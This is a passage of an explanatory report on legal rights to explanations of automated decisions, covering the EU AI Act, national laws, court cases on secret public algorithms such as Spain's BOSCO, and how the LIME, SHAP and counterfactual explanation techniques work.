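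The AI Act might require an explanation of what a human contributed to a decision, which the GDPR does not explicitly require. The Court's test in CK's case concerns how software used her data. Article 86 also requires the main elements of the decision, which should include the human's contribution if the process is mixed. The officer who refused the loan would then have to mention the payslips as well as the 571 points.

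But Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. BEUC and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, both read this as giving the GDPR priority when software alone has decided. The Consumer Credit Directive would presumably take priority for most consumer loans too. Article 86 should matter most for job applicants and benefit claimants whose cases a person decides with substantial help from AI, because neither the GDPR nor EU credit law gives them the same right.

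### Does Article 86 already apply?

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. It moved the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 has formally applied since August because it is in Chapter IX, which kept its original date.

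In practice, Article 86 probably gives nobody an explanation yet. It covers only high-risk AI systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk has been postponed. A claimant could reasonably reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. But under the Act's transitional rule, if a high-risk system was already in use before the new date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that uses its scoring model today can therefore argue that it has no duty under Article 86 now, and will have none in December 2027 either unless somebody substantially redesigns the model.

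The amendment doesn't mention Article 86, so the legislators may not have thought about it. Still, it's fairly clear that the combined effect is to postpone the right along with the high-risk rules, and for many private systems the delay may never end.

The Netherlands' Tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en Constitutionele toetsing (2026), a parliamentary committee on fundamental rights, warned in April, while the amendment was still under negotiation, that a later date would exempt more systems and give companies a reason to put products on the market before the rules began. Europe's data protection authorities had asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, including those on transparency. The final text made no such exception for high-risk systems.

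Older systems may remain exempt for a long time. A recital to the amendment refers to the date when the first unit of a given type and model came onto the market, so a bank that buys a copy in 2028 could also claim the exemption if the product was launched in 2027. But systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age. Benefit claimants could then have a right under the AI Act that borrowers and job applicants lack.

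The postponed sections also include the duty to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system on them. Without that notice, a rejected job applicant may not know there was a system to ask about.

Once the right takes effect, someone who gets no explanation can complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks whether products on the market comply with the law. BEUC wants people to request an explanation first and complain if the answer suggests a breach. It also wants a deployer that refuses a request to explain its refusal within a short deadline. Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that this complaint counts as a legal remedy.

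The amended Act gives a more useful power to authorities that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 77, they can obtain documentation about AI systems through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the company for it if necessary. An ombudsman investigating a lender like Svea Ekonomi could in future request the records kept under the Act, though many of those records won't exist until the high-risk documentation rules start.

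### Workers in Spain and an unfinished treaty

Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026 instead bases disclosure on the employment relationship. Since 5 October 2026, it has required employers to tell each worker in writing that automated decision systems exist in the workplace. If a system helps to decide pay, hours, tasks, promotion, place of work or dismissal, the employer must also explain its criteria and operating rules. Rijo (2026), in *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*, reports that new staff must receive this information before they start. Existing staff can ask for it, and the employer then has 30 working days to reply.

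A delivery rider could therefore learn how the company's software distributes shifts before losing any, and without proving that the software alone made the decision. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, German consumers got an explanation only after a refusal. But the rider's explanation is only system-level. The rider could learn that the software counts late deliveries, but not whether it recorded last Tuesday's delivery correctly. To find that out, the rider would need a decision-level explanation under the GDPR or, eventually, the AI Act.

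The decree covers employment relationships that last more than four weeks, and it also covers public employees. It apparently does little for rejected job applicants, who never start work. According to Rijo, employers have to describe their own system in concrete terms and can't just refer to the law or a collective agreement, as they can for some other terms of employment. They also can't wait for the template that the state employment service is due to provide.

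The modernised version of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, contains a still broader right. It would let people learn the reasoning behind data processing whenever an organisation applied the results to them, even if software did not make the decision alone. This would cover the loan applicant, but the treaty binds states, so she could use the right against a bank only after her country had put it into national law. The modernising protocol dates from 2018 and needs 38 ratifications to take effect without the remaining parties. At the end of 2025 it still had fewer than 38.

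*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives a good reason for the broader wording. Many of the risks of discrimination are much the same whether or not a human signs the decision, partly because some officials try to reduce their own responsibility by following the computer's advice. The study also recommended rules for particular sectors instead of one law for all AI. The credit directive and the Spanish decree, which came later, are both sector-specific, and so far they cover more ordinary decisions than Article 86 does.

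### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, entitles every refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either include the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

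Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. The reasons it gives must be the main ones and accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. The regulation's official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

For scoring systems, the commentary also describes two ways to pick the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who just passed, or with everyone who applied. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Suppose the woman's scorecard includes these figures, which are invented:

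| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 40 | 62 | 22 | 55 | 15 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 70 | 85 | 15 | 92 | 22 |
| Time at current address | 12 | 20 | 8 | 18 | 6 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 33 | 3 | 41 | 11 |

If the bank gives three reasons, the first method's list includes her short time at her address, and the second's includes her recent credit applications instead. Both lists are accurate and lawful, but neither necessarily shows her the easiest way to gain the 29 points she lacks.

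The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted or how much it mattered. "Length of credit history" would satisfy the rule without telling her how long a history she needs. The CJEU expects more from a European company in cases like CK's. But the American applicant doesn't have to show that software made the decision, and she gets her answer in weeks, while CK waited years. If the lender used a credit bureau's report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, also entitles her to the score the lender used, the main factors behind it and a free copy of the report, so that she can dispute mistakes.

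An applicant who does not get proper reasons can sue for her actual losses, and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 if she sues individually. The reasons may also reveal discrimination, which was one purpose of requiring them.

In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including two about these notices. In the first, from 2022, the Bureau had told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to state the specific reasons for a refusal. In the second, from 2023, it had warned them against choosing the nearest item from the sample checklist when that item did not reflect the real reason. For example, if a bank refused someone because of what she bought, "insufficient projected income" might be too vague or false.

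The withdrawal did not change the Act, Regulation B or the commentary. A lender still has to give accurate and specific reasons, and those texts make no exception for models that are hard to understand. Lenders lost a plain statement of how the agency read the law, and they may have less reason to fear an investigation. A bank could now argue in court that an approximate reason is good enough for a complex model, but it would have to explain how such a reason accurately describes the factors it considered.

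### Colorado and California

Individual states have tried to extend explanations beyond credit. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on the use of high-risk AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. It would have required companies to state the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, how far the AI contributed and what data it used. It would also have let people correct the data and appeal, to a human if possible. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect, and its successor, SB 26-189, is not due to take effect until 1 January 2027.

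From the same date, rules from California's privacy agency require businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions to tell people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. If a person asks, the business must explain the technology's logic and how it led to that person's result. The state's privacy law applies only to businesses above a certain size or with large amounts of personal data, and individuals can't sue over a missing explanation.

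The California rules cover only technology that replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, consider it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. The officer in the example meets all these conditions, so the rules don't cover the woman's loan. Even without the officer, they might not help her, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the personal information that federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws already cover. The old federal duty to give reasons is therefore still more useful than the new rules to a Californian seeking a loan. A job applicant, who has no comparable federal right, stands to gain more from the new rules.

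### Britain, China and Canada

Britain inherited Article 22 of the GDPR and has since rewritten it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make solely automated decisions in more situations, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must give people information about significant decisions that affect them and keep safeguards like the GDPR's, including human intervention. The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR in a similar direction.

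The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. This writes the European regulators' warning about token reviewers into law, and it would cover refusals confirmed by an employee who approves 400 of them a day. It does not help the woman whose officer considered her case properly. British courts may take the CJEU's judgment in CK's case into account but don't have to follow it, so a British applicant can be less sure than one in the EU how much detail she can demand.

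China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on their rights and interests. It also gives them a separate right to refuse decisions made only by automated means. The word "only" appears in the second right but not the first, so the right to an explanation may extend to decisions in which a person took some part. European law could use the same distinction. But the Chinese law does not define a "major" effect or set out what an explanation must contain. People can sue a company that rejects their request. The law also covers state bodies, but a right to question official decisions protects people less where courts and the press are not independent of the government.

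Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, so it would cover a visa application or a benefit claim but not a bank loan. It applies to software that makes an administrative decision or supports the official who does, so a department can't avoid it by having an official sign the decision. Before using a system, the department rates its likely impact on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, a general explanation of common outcomes may be enough. At the higher levels, the department must give the person a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached its decision. It also has to tell people how they can challenge the decision.

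The directive is an instruction from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the federal administration, not an act of parliament. A claimant who gets no explanation has to rely on ordinary appeals and judicial review. Enforcement therefore depends a good deal on the government supervising itself. The directive also requires departments to publish their impact assessments, so people outside the government can check a system before it makes a decision against them.

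## What can the public find out about the state's own systems?

A person who asks for an explanation learns about one decision, and many faults can't be seen in a single case. Suppose an agency's software rejects 500,000 benefit applications, 10,000 of them wrongly because it applies an income limit to groups the law exempts. Each of those 10,000 applicants gets a letter saying that their income was too high. The letter accurately describes what the software did but leaves out the exemption check it should have made. If one in a hundred of these applicants asks for more detail, the agency sends further letters to 100 households that don't know about each other.

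Discrimination is even harder to see in a single case. A man who learns that his address lowered his score can't tell whether the same rule lowers the scores of most immigrants in his city. To find out, he would have to compare many people's results, but he doesn't have the data and usually has no right to demand it.

Public disclosure lets people with more time and skill than most people affected by its decisions examine a program. A journalist or a trade union can compare the program's rules with the statute and look for people it treats wrongly. Members of parliament can ask why a ministry chose those rules. Public disclosure can also alert people who never receive a decision, such as those who are not told that a fraud model has selected them for investigation.

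The public can request documents about a system under a freedom of information law, or read any descriptions the authority routinely publishes. A seven-year lawsuit over a Spanish program called BOSCO shows what a request can achieve and how long it can take.

### An electricity discount and a program that gave no reasons

BOSCO determines who gets the *bono social*, a discount on the electricity bills of vulnerable households. A decree of October 2017 sets the conditions, including an income limit that rises with the size of the household and with circumstances such as disability or single parenthood. Some groups qualify whatever their income, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, the discount was worth €85 a year to someone earning less than €940 a month, and €137 to someone earning less than €470.

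People apply to their electricity company, which enters their details in BOSCO. The program reports whether the applicant meets the requirements, and the company must follow the result. BOSCO gives no reason unless the check itself fails. No official looks at the case. In November 2024, Spain's data protection authority classed the result as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* reports that the number of recipients then fell from 2.4 million to about 1.5 million, although an estimated 4.5 million people met the criteria. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) gives different figures, with 1.1 million recipients out of 5.5 million potential ones. Many eligible people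 never applied, perhaps because of the paperwork or because they hadn't heard of the discount, so BOSCO can't explain the whole gap. But more than half a million people applied unsuccessfully.

Some of them contacted Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public institutions. One was a retired widow who had applied through the means test. BOSCO rejected her automatically, although FSFE says her status entitled her to the discount even if her income was above the limit. Civio concluded that the program was wrongly rejecting widows and requiring large families to give a form of consent that was not in the regulations.

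### Seven years of refusals

In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. The ministry didn't reply, so Civio complained to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance, Spain's freedom of information authority. In February 2019 the Council granted access to the specification and the test results, but accepted that intellectual property protected the code.

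A court in Madrid dismissed Civio's appeal in December 2021, and the National Court dismissed another in April 2024. By then the state was also citing security as a reason to withhold the code. An official who managed the ministry's IT systems warned that attackers with the code could find a flaw unknown to the ministry's staff, then read applicants' records, including records of disability or gender-based violence, or try to reach other databases. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) highlights the official's warning that attackers might also use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre, a government security body, added that disclosing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more severe.

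The National Court also held that BOSCO was only a tool, and that judges could still review whether each refusal was lawful. But a judge who overturns one refusal restores only that person's discount, and has no way of finding everyone else whom the same line of code excluded.

### The Supreme Court and "digital democracy"

Spain's Supreme Court reversed these decisions on 11 September 2025. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) requires the state to give Civio access to the code. Spanish transparency law lists interests that can justify withholding information, but an authority must weigh them against the public interest in each case. The Supreme Court found that the National Court had not done this for the security interest.

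The state was right that copyright covers the program, and Civio conceded this at the hearing. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment. That purpose matters much less when the state has written a program for its own public duties and doesn't compete in any market. The mere possibility of someone misusing the code was not enough to keep it secret.

The Cryptologic Centre argued that disclosing source code makes any program less secure. The judges thought that if this alone justified a refusal, nobody could ever obtain source code under the transparency law. The code contains no applicants' personal data. Outside scrutiny can also uncover weaknesses that the authority has missed. The judgment mentions Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app, whose code the government had published.

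On the other side, BOSCO affects the rights of poor households, and those it rejects get no explanation. Because it is automatic, any error has what the court calls a "multiplier effect". Spain also had no independent authority to check that such programs worked properly. The state had provided a functional description, but the judges held that Civio needed the code to check in detail whether the program followed the regulations.

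The court connects this to "digital democracy", meaning that transparency, participation and accountability also apply to the state's use of software. Public authorities must explain intelligibly how the algorithms behind decisions about citizens work, so that citizens can understand, scrutinise and take part in public administration. The remedy is narrower than this principle, since Civio won access to a document but the judgment gives applicants no say in BOSCO's rules. The legal basis for the ruling was a 2013 transparency law, together with a constitutional right of access to public records.

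### How far the judgment reaches

The ruling says that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code, so another authority can still argue that a description of its own system is enough. Civio went further, announcing that the ruling applied to any algorithm that public administrations use and that affects citizens.

Several facts that helped Civio may not hold in the next case. The state owned BOSCO, whereas a supplier that sells its software to many authorities has a real commercial interest in secrecy. BOSCO also decided by itself, without giving reasons. And it translates written regulations into code, so a reader can compare the two. *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública*, a 2026 paper by Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the ruling, distinguishes such rule-based programs from deep learning. Civio would learn much less from the code of a deep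 learning model.

Giving one organisation access to the code does not make it public. The court suggested that the state could protect its copyright by forbidding Civio to distribute the code or by requiring it to keep what it read confidential. Civio could then report an error, but other people could not verify it.

*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), a Spanish law article, argues for a stricter standard. It says the state should have to be as open about its algorithms as about its regulations, because both fix the outcome of decisions in advance. The Supreme Court refused to treat BOSCO as a regulation, but the argument has force. A government must publish a regulation before enforcing it, even if nobody sues to see it, and for an applicant whom BOSCO rejects, the program has the same effect as a regulation.

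At the end of 2025, Civio still did not have the code, and it made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. In August 2026, its public case file, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, included the ministry's functional analysis and use cases but no source code. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes a new Civio project to record which authorities resist the ruling and take two or three of them to court. Such delays are common in Spain, where Civio counted more than a thousand transparency rulings that authorities had not obeyed between 2015 and March 2025.

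The source code has therefore not yet helped any applicant. Civio reported the known faults in 2019 without it, which weakens the claim that source code is indispensable. The code may still contain other errors that nobody has noticed.

### A fraud model, teachers' scores and a prison sentence

Courts elsewhere have ruled on secret systems without ordering anyone to publish them. The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for benefit and tax fraud. The system combined records that public bodies normally kept apart, such as those on work, taxes, housing and debts, and flagged people who might deserve an investigation. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to them, and it did not routinely tell people that SyRI had processed their data.

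Civil rights organisations, a trade union and two writers sued. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. A state may interfere with that right only in a proportionate way, and the court could not check whether SyRI met that test. The parties disagreed about whether SyRI used self-learning methods, and the judges had too little information to decide who was right. They were also concerned about discrimination, since the authorities had used SyRI in so-called problem districts. The court declared the legislation non-binding but did not order the government to publish the model, and the government did not appeal.

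The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model that estimates how much each teacher has contributed to pupils' test results. The district used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' employment. The software company SAS owned the model and treated its equations and code as trade secrets, so even the district could not recalculate a score. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one teacher's score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' scores.

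In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let the teachers' procedural due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their performance scores were correct. The judge accepted that SAS, the company that calculated the scores, could keep its algorithm secret. But he reasoned that if a public employer can't offer due process while relying on a secret algorithm, the remedy is to stop the employer from using it that way. The district settled later that year, before trial, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

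Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a car that police had linked to a shooting. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison referred to his high risk scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool. The company behind COMPAS would not disclose how it weighed the answers and records that went into a score. Loomis argued that this denied him due process because he could not challenge the score's accuracy.

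The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the information that went into the score, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. Courts could go on using COMPAS, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports containing the scores also had to carry warnings, including that the method was secret and that studies had raised questions about its treatment of minorities. These warnings are of limited help because they don't tell a judge how unreliable a score may be, or whether it is too high or too low for a particular defendant.

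### Why the courts reached different results

The claimants relied on different rights. Civio wanted a document, and a transparency law entitles anyone to ask for one, so the natural remedy was to hand it over. The Dutch claimants challenged the state's power to process people's data, so the state had to justify itself, and its secrecy counted against it. The Houston teachers and Loomis relied on due process, which gives the public no general right to see how a system works.

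The teachers did better than Loomis on due process partly because the courts saw the scores' role differently. The Texas court treated the scores as the basis for dismissals, while the Wisconsin court treated COMPAS as one factor among several and said that a decisive score would have raised due process problems. This distinction gives decision-makers a reason to be vague about how much a score mattered. A judge can say it was only one factor, and the defendant can't test how much it influenced the sentence. The GDPR has a similar weakness when an official signs off on the software's result.

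Ownership also affected the remedy. A Spanish court could order the state to disclose its own program. In Houston, a private company owned the secret program, and the judge avoided a conflict with the company's rights by examining how the school district used the scores. The Dutch court likewise stopped the use of a system it had not seen. Stopping a system can help the people affected more than disclosure would, but the public still can't examine the old model to learn what went wrong, or tell whether its successor repeats the error.

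### Other requests for source code

France has gone further than most countries in treating code as an ordinary public record. Its Digital Republic Act of 2016 lists source code among the administrative documents that people can request. The tax authority had already released the code of its income tax calculator that year, after a researcher took it to court. When computer scientists later tried to use the published files, they found that the code wouldn't run because parts were missing, and they needed the authority's help to reconstruct the full calculation.

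In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published its analysis of a program that scores French benefit claimants for the risk of overpayment. The group had obtained old versions of the code from the family benefits fund. The code showed that low income, unemployment and living in a deprived neighbourhood all raised a claimant's score. The public could not have learned this from letters to individual claimants. The fund refused to release the version then in use, arguing that doing so would help fraudsters.

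The French government released the code of Parcoursup, the national platform that matches applicants to university places, but not the tools that many universities used to rank applicants. These rankings largely determined who got in. A student union sued for the tools and lost because the law protected the secrecy of the admissions committees' deliberations. In April 2020, France's Constitutional Council accepted that secrecy but required each institution to publish its criteria after the admissions round and to say how far it had used algorithms.

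Some refusals matter less than others. FSFE also describes a Dutch volunteer who failed to get the code of the app that streams parliamentary debates. He reasonably wanted to run it on his own devices, but the app isn't used to make decisions about people.

### Publishing without waiting for a request

A request is possible only if someone knows that a system exists. France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom therefore expect authorities to describe their systems without being asked:

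| | France | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Digital Republic Act, 2016 | Government policy, with a national register since December 2022 | Government policy, compulsory for central departments since 2024 |
| Who should publish | Public bodies with at least 50 staff | All authorities, with ministries committed to listing their most important systems | Central departments and many of their agencies |
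| What they publish | The rules of the main algorithms behind individual decisions | Purpose, legal basis, data, method, human involvement, risks and supplier | A plain summary, then the responsible team, purpose, human oversight, data, technical details and risks |
| Number of entries | No official central register | Roughly 1,000 in 2025 | 33 in January 2025 |

French law has the strongest sanction. An authority that uses an algorithm to make an individual decision must say so in the decision. If the person asks, it must also explain which data and parameters it used and how it weighted them in that case. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without the notice has been void. Both duties also apply when a person contributed to the decision, but a missing notice does not then make it void. Authorities have complied poorly with their duty to publish information about their algorithms.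 France's rights ombudsman drew attention to the problem in 2024, and that year a group of volunteers began compiling the inventory that the state had not produced.

The Dutch register followed the SyRI judgment and the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. It covers simple calculation rules as well as AI, and municipalities have contributed many of the entries. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that only 5 per cent of the 433 AI systems that central government bodies had told it about were in the register. Some of the others were experiments, which there was less reason to list. But for more than half of the systems, the organisations had not assessed the risks, so they could not have fully explained them to the public.

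Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with people directly. Authorities can leave out information that freedom of information law would let them withhold. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records and criticised the slow progress. The National Audit Office had already counted more than 70 uses of AI in a survey of government bodies, though not all fell within the standard. Neither the British nor the Dutch scheme gives individuals a claim against an authority that leaves a system out.

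Even a complete register would not reveal some of the most important faults. The public would have learned from an honest entry for BOSCO that the program checks applicants against the 2017 decree and that no official reviews the result. The second fact would have been useful, but the entry would have described what the program was supposed to do, not what it actually did to the widows. To find such errors, outsiders need test results, rejection rates for different groups, or successful appeals sorted by cause. The public could often learn more from those figures than from the code, and they are easier to read.

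A register is more useful as a starting point for questions. Once people know a system exists and who supplied it, they can request its contracts, tests and impact assessments by name. Civio, which had to learn about BOSCO's faults from the people the software rejected, is campaigning for a compulsory national register in Spain.

### Security and gaming

Authorities that refuse disclosure often mention two separate worries together: security, which concerns people who break into a system, and gaming, which concerns people who use it as intended.

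Security engineers have long held that a system should stay safe even if an attacker knows how it works, so only details such as passwords and personal data have to remain secret. An old program may fall short of this standard, and the authority may need time to repair it before anyone sees the code. That justifies a delay, or inspection on the authority's premises, but not permanent secrecy, especially if the authority can't name a specific weakness. In the BOSCO case, the state had seven years to fix any weaknesses.

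There was little risk of applicants gaming BOSCO, because the criteria were already public in the decree. Anyone could look up the income limit, and knowing how the program did its calculations would not have helped anyone meet it.

The argument is much stronger for fraud detection, where authorities choose indicators that the law doesn't list. If a model flags claims that come from a certain kind of bank account, organised fraudsters can open another kind. As with the Finnish credit score, the argument is weaker for characteristics that people can't easily change. In 2024 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions released an internal analysis of a model that selects benefit claims for investigation. It found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but the department blacked out the details of which groups the model picked too often. Fraudsters would probably have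 gained little from the age figures, while people in the affected groups would have learned that they had reason to complain.

An authority can often separate information that helps fraudsters from information the public needs. It can publish the types of data it uses, its error rates and the results for different groups, while showing exact thresholds only to an auditor or a court. It can also check some cases at random, which catches people who have learned to avoid being flagged by the model and shows how often the model is right compared with chance.

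## How do techniques for explaining a model work?

Unlike BOSCO, which follows rules that somebody wrote, a neural network behaves according to numbers set during training. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* describes a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from three inputs. Even this network has hundreds of such numbers, and none of them means much on its own.

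An organisation that has to explain a decision by such a model usually computes a post-hoc explanation. In the best-known techniques, software changes some of the applicant's details, runs the altered versions through the model and looks for a pattern in the results, so nobody has to look inside the model. Different techniques look for different patterns, so they can give different explanations for the same refusal.

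Two hypothetical lenders illustrate the differences. Both consider only whether an applicant has a steady job and whether they have a clean payment record, meaning no missed payments. All four combinations are equally common, and both lenders approve anyone who scores at least 45.

| The applicant has | Score at lender F | Score at lender G |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 20 |
| A steady job only | 30 | 45 |
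| No missed payments only | 30 | 45 |
| Both | 80 | 50 |
| Average of the four | 40 | 40 |

An applicant with neither scores 20, and both models reject the application. The table describes each model completely, so readers can check what each technique leaves out.

### LIME: a simple formula for one neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Their idea was that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave fairly simply for people who resemble one particular applicant. LIME works like this:

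1. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, changing a random selection of inputs in each.
2. It runs the copies through the model and records the scores.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles the real file.
4. It looks for a short formula that reproduces the recorded scores, with errors on the most similar copies counting most.

The software chooses the formula g that makes this total as small as possible:

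> Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's score for an altered copy z, g(z) is the short formula's score for it, and π(z) is the copy's weight. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps the formula to a few inputs. The result is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for its share in the output.

Explanation techniques such as LIME can reveal faults that an accuracy figure hides. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94 per cent of new examples right. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

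The result depends on how large a neighbourhood the software uses. Suppose it fits a formula of this kind to the two lenders and counts only people who differ from the applicant in one respect. Each input then adds 10 points at F and 25 at G, so the inputs seem to matter more at G. If all four combinations count equally, the inputs seem to matter more at F. A steady job at F adds 10 points for someone with missed payments and 50 for someone without them, an average of 30. At G it adds 25 and 5, an average of 15.

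Neither neighbourhood is the correct one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* shows that if the score is wavy enough, widening the neighbourhood can turn an apparent increase into a decrease. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no simple formula that fits if the model's behaviour changes sharply even close to the applicant, and they suggest telling users how well the formula fits. The random copies also add variation, which is partly why Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, give LIME their lowest rating for stability.

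### SHAP: sharing out the difference from the average

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. It treats the model's inputs as the contributors and divides the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among them.

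The calculation starts from the average score, 40, which is the best guess when nothing is known about the applicant. The software then adds the applicant's details one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. Because the order affects these changes, the software averages them over every possible order.

| | Lender F | Lender G |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all applicants | 40 | 40 |
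| Average score of applicants without a steady job | (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 | (20 + 45) / 2 = 32.5 |
| This applicant's score | 20 | 20 |
| Effect of having no steady job, if it comes first | 25 − 40 = −15 | 32.5 − 40 = −7.5 |
| Effect of having no steady job, if it comes second | 20 − 25 = −5 | 20 − 32.5 = −12.5 |
| SHAP value | (−15 − 5) / 2 = −10 | (−7.5 − 12.5) / 2 = −10 |

The figures for missed payments are the same, because the two inputs have identical roles at each lender. SHAP therefore gives each input minus 10 at both lenders, and 40 − 10 − 10 = 20.

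For a model with n inputs, the SHAP value of input i is:

> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others vary. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this share is always one half. The number of sets doubles with every additional input and passes a million at 20 inputs, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

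Lundberg and Lee defend this calculation by proving that no other additive attribution meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the applicant's score, missing inputs must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every situation. LIME's usual settings can violate these conditions, but with the right weights its local fit produces SHAP values.

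The proof doesn't determine which average to start from, a choice that American lenders also face when they select reasons for a refusal. Someone also has to decide how the inputs that aren't yet fixed should vary. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes the widely used version, which ignores how those inputs relate to the fixed ones. It may therefore average over people who hardly exist, such as 19-year-olds with thirty years of credit history. This makes no difference for the two lenders, because all four combinations are equally common.

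### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

The CJEU suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough to explain a credit profile. A bank might tell someone who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000.

To find one, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* has software search for an altered file x′ that reaches a target score y′ while staying as close as possible to the real file x. The software minimises:

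> λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The expression before the plus sign is a penalty for missing the target, and d is the distance between the two files. The software increases λ until the altered file comes close enough to the target. To measure distance, it divides the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, then adds up the results. Without the division, a €1,000 change in income would count as a thousand times larger than one more year in a job. Measuring distance as a sum also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

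The paper's tests on law students show that the results depend on how distance is measured. With a cruder measure, the search suggested a previous grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7, and it gave some students fractions or negative numbers for race. A better measure, with race limited to the two values in the data, produced usable statements. For example, one black student would have had an average predicted grade if the student had been white and had scored higher on the entrance test. This is evidence that the model penalised black students. The statements for white students came from the same model but didn't mention race, so a counterfactual that leaves race out doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

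### One attribution, two routes to approval

At lender F, the refused applicant needs to change both inputs. A steady job or a clean payment record alone would raise the score to 30, but the two together would raise it to 80. At lender G, either one is enough, because it raises the score to exactly 45. Someone who spent a year finding a steady job and then reapplied would get the loan from G but be refused again by F, even though the two lenders' SHAP explanations are identical.

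The SHAP values are correct. The applicant is 20 points below the average at both lenders, and SHAP always splits that gap equally between two interchangeable inputs, whatever scores lie in between. The calculation doesn't use the pass mark. If G raised its pass mark to 50, the applicant would need both changes there too, and the SHAP values would still be minus 10 and minus 10.

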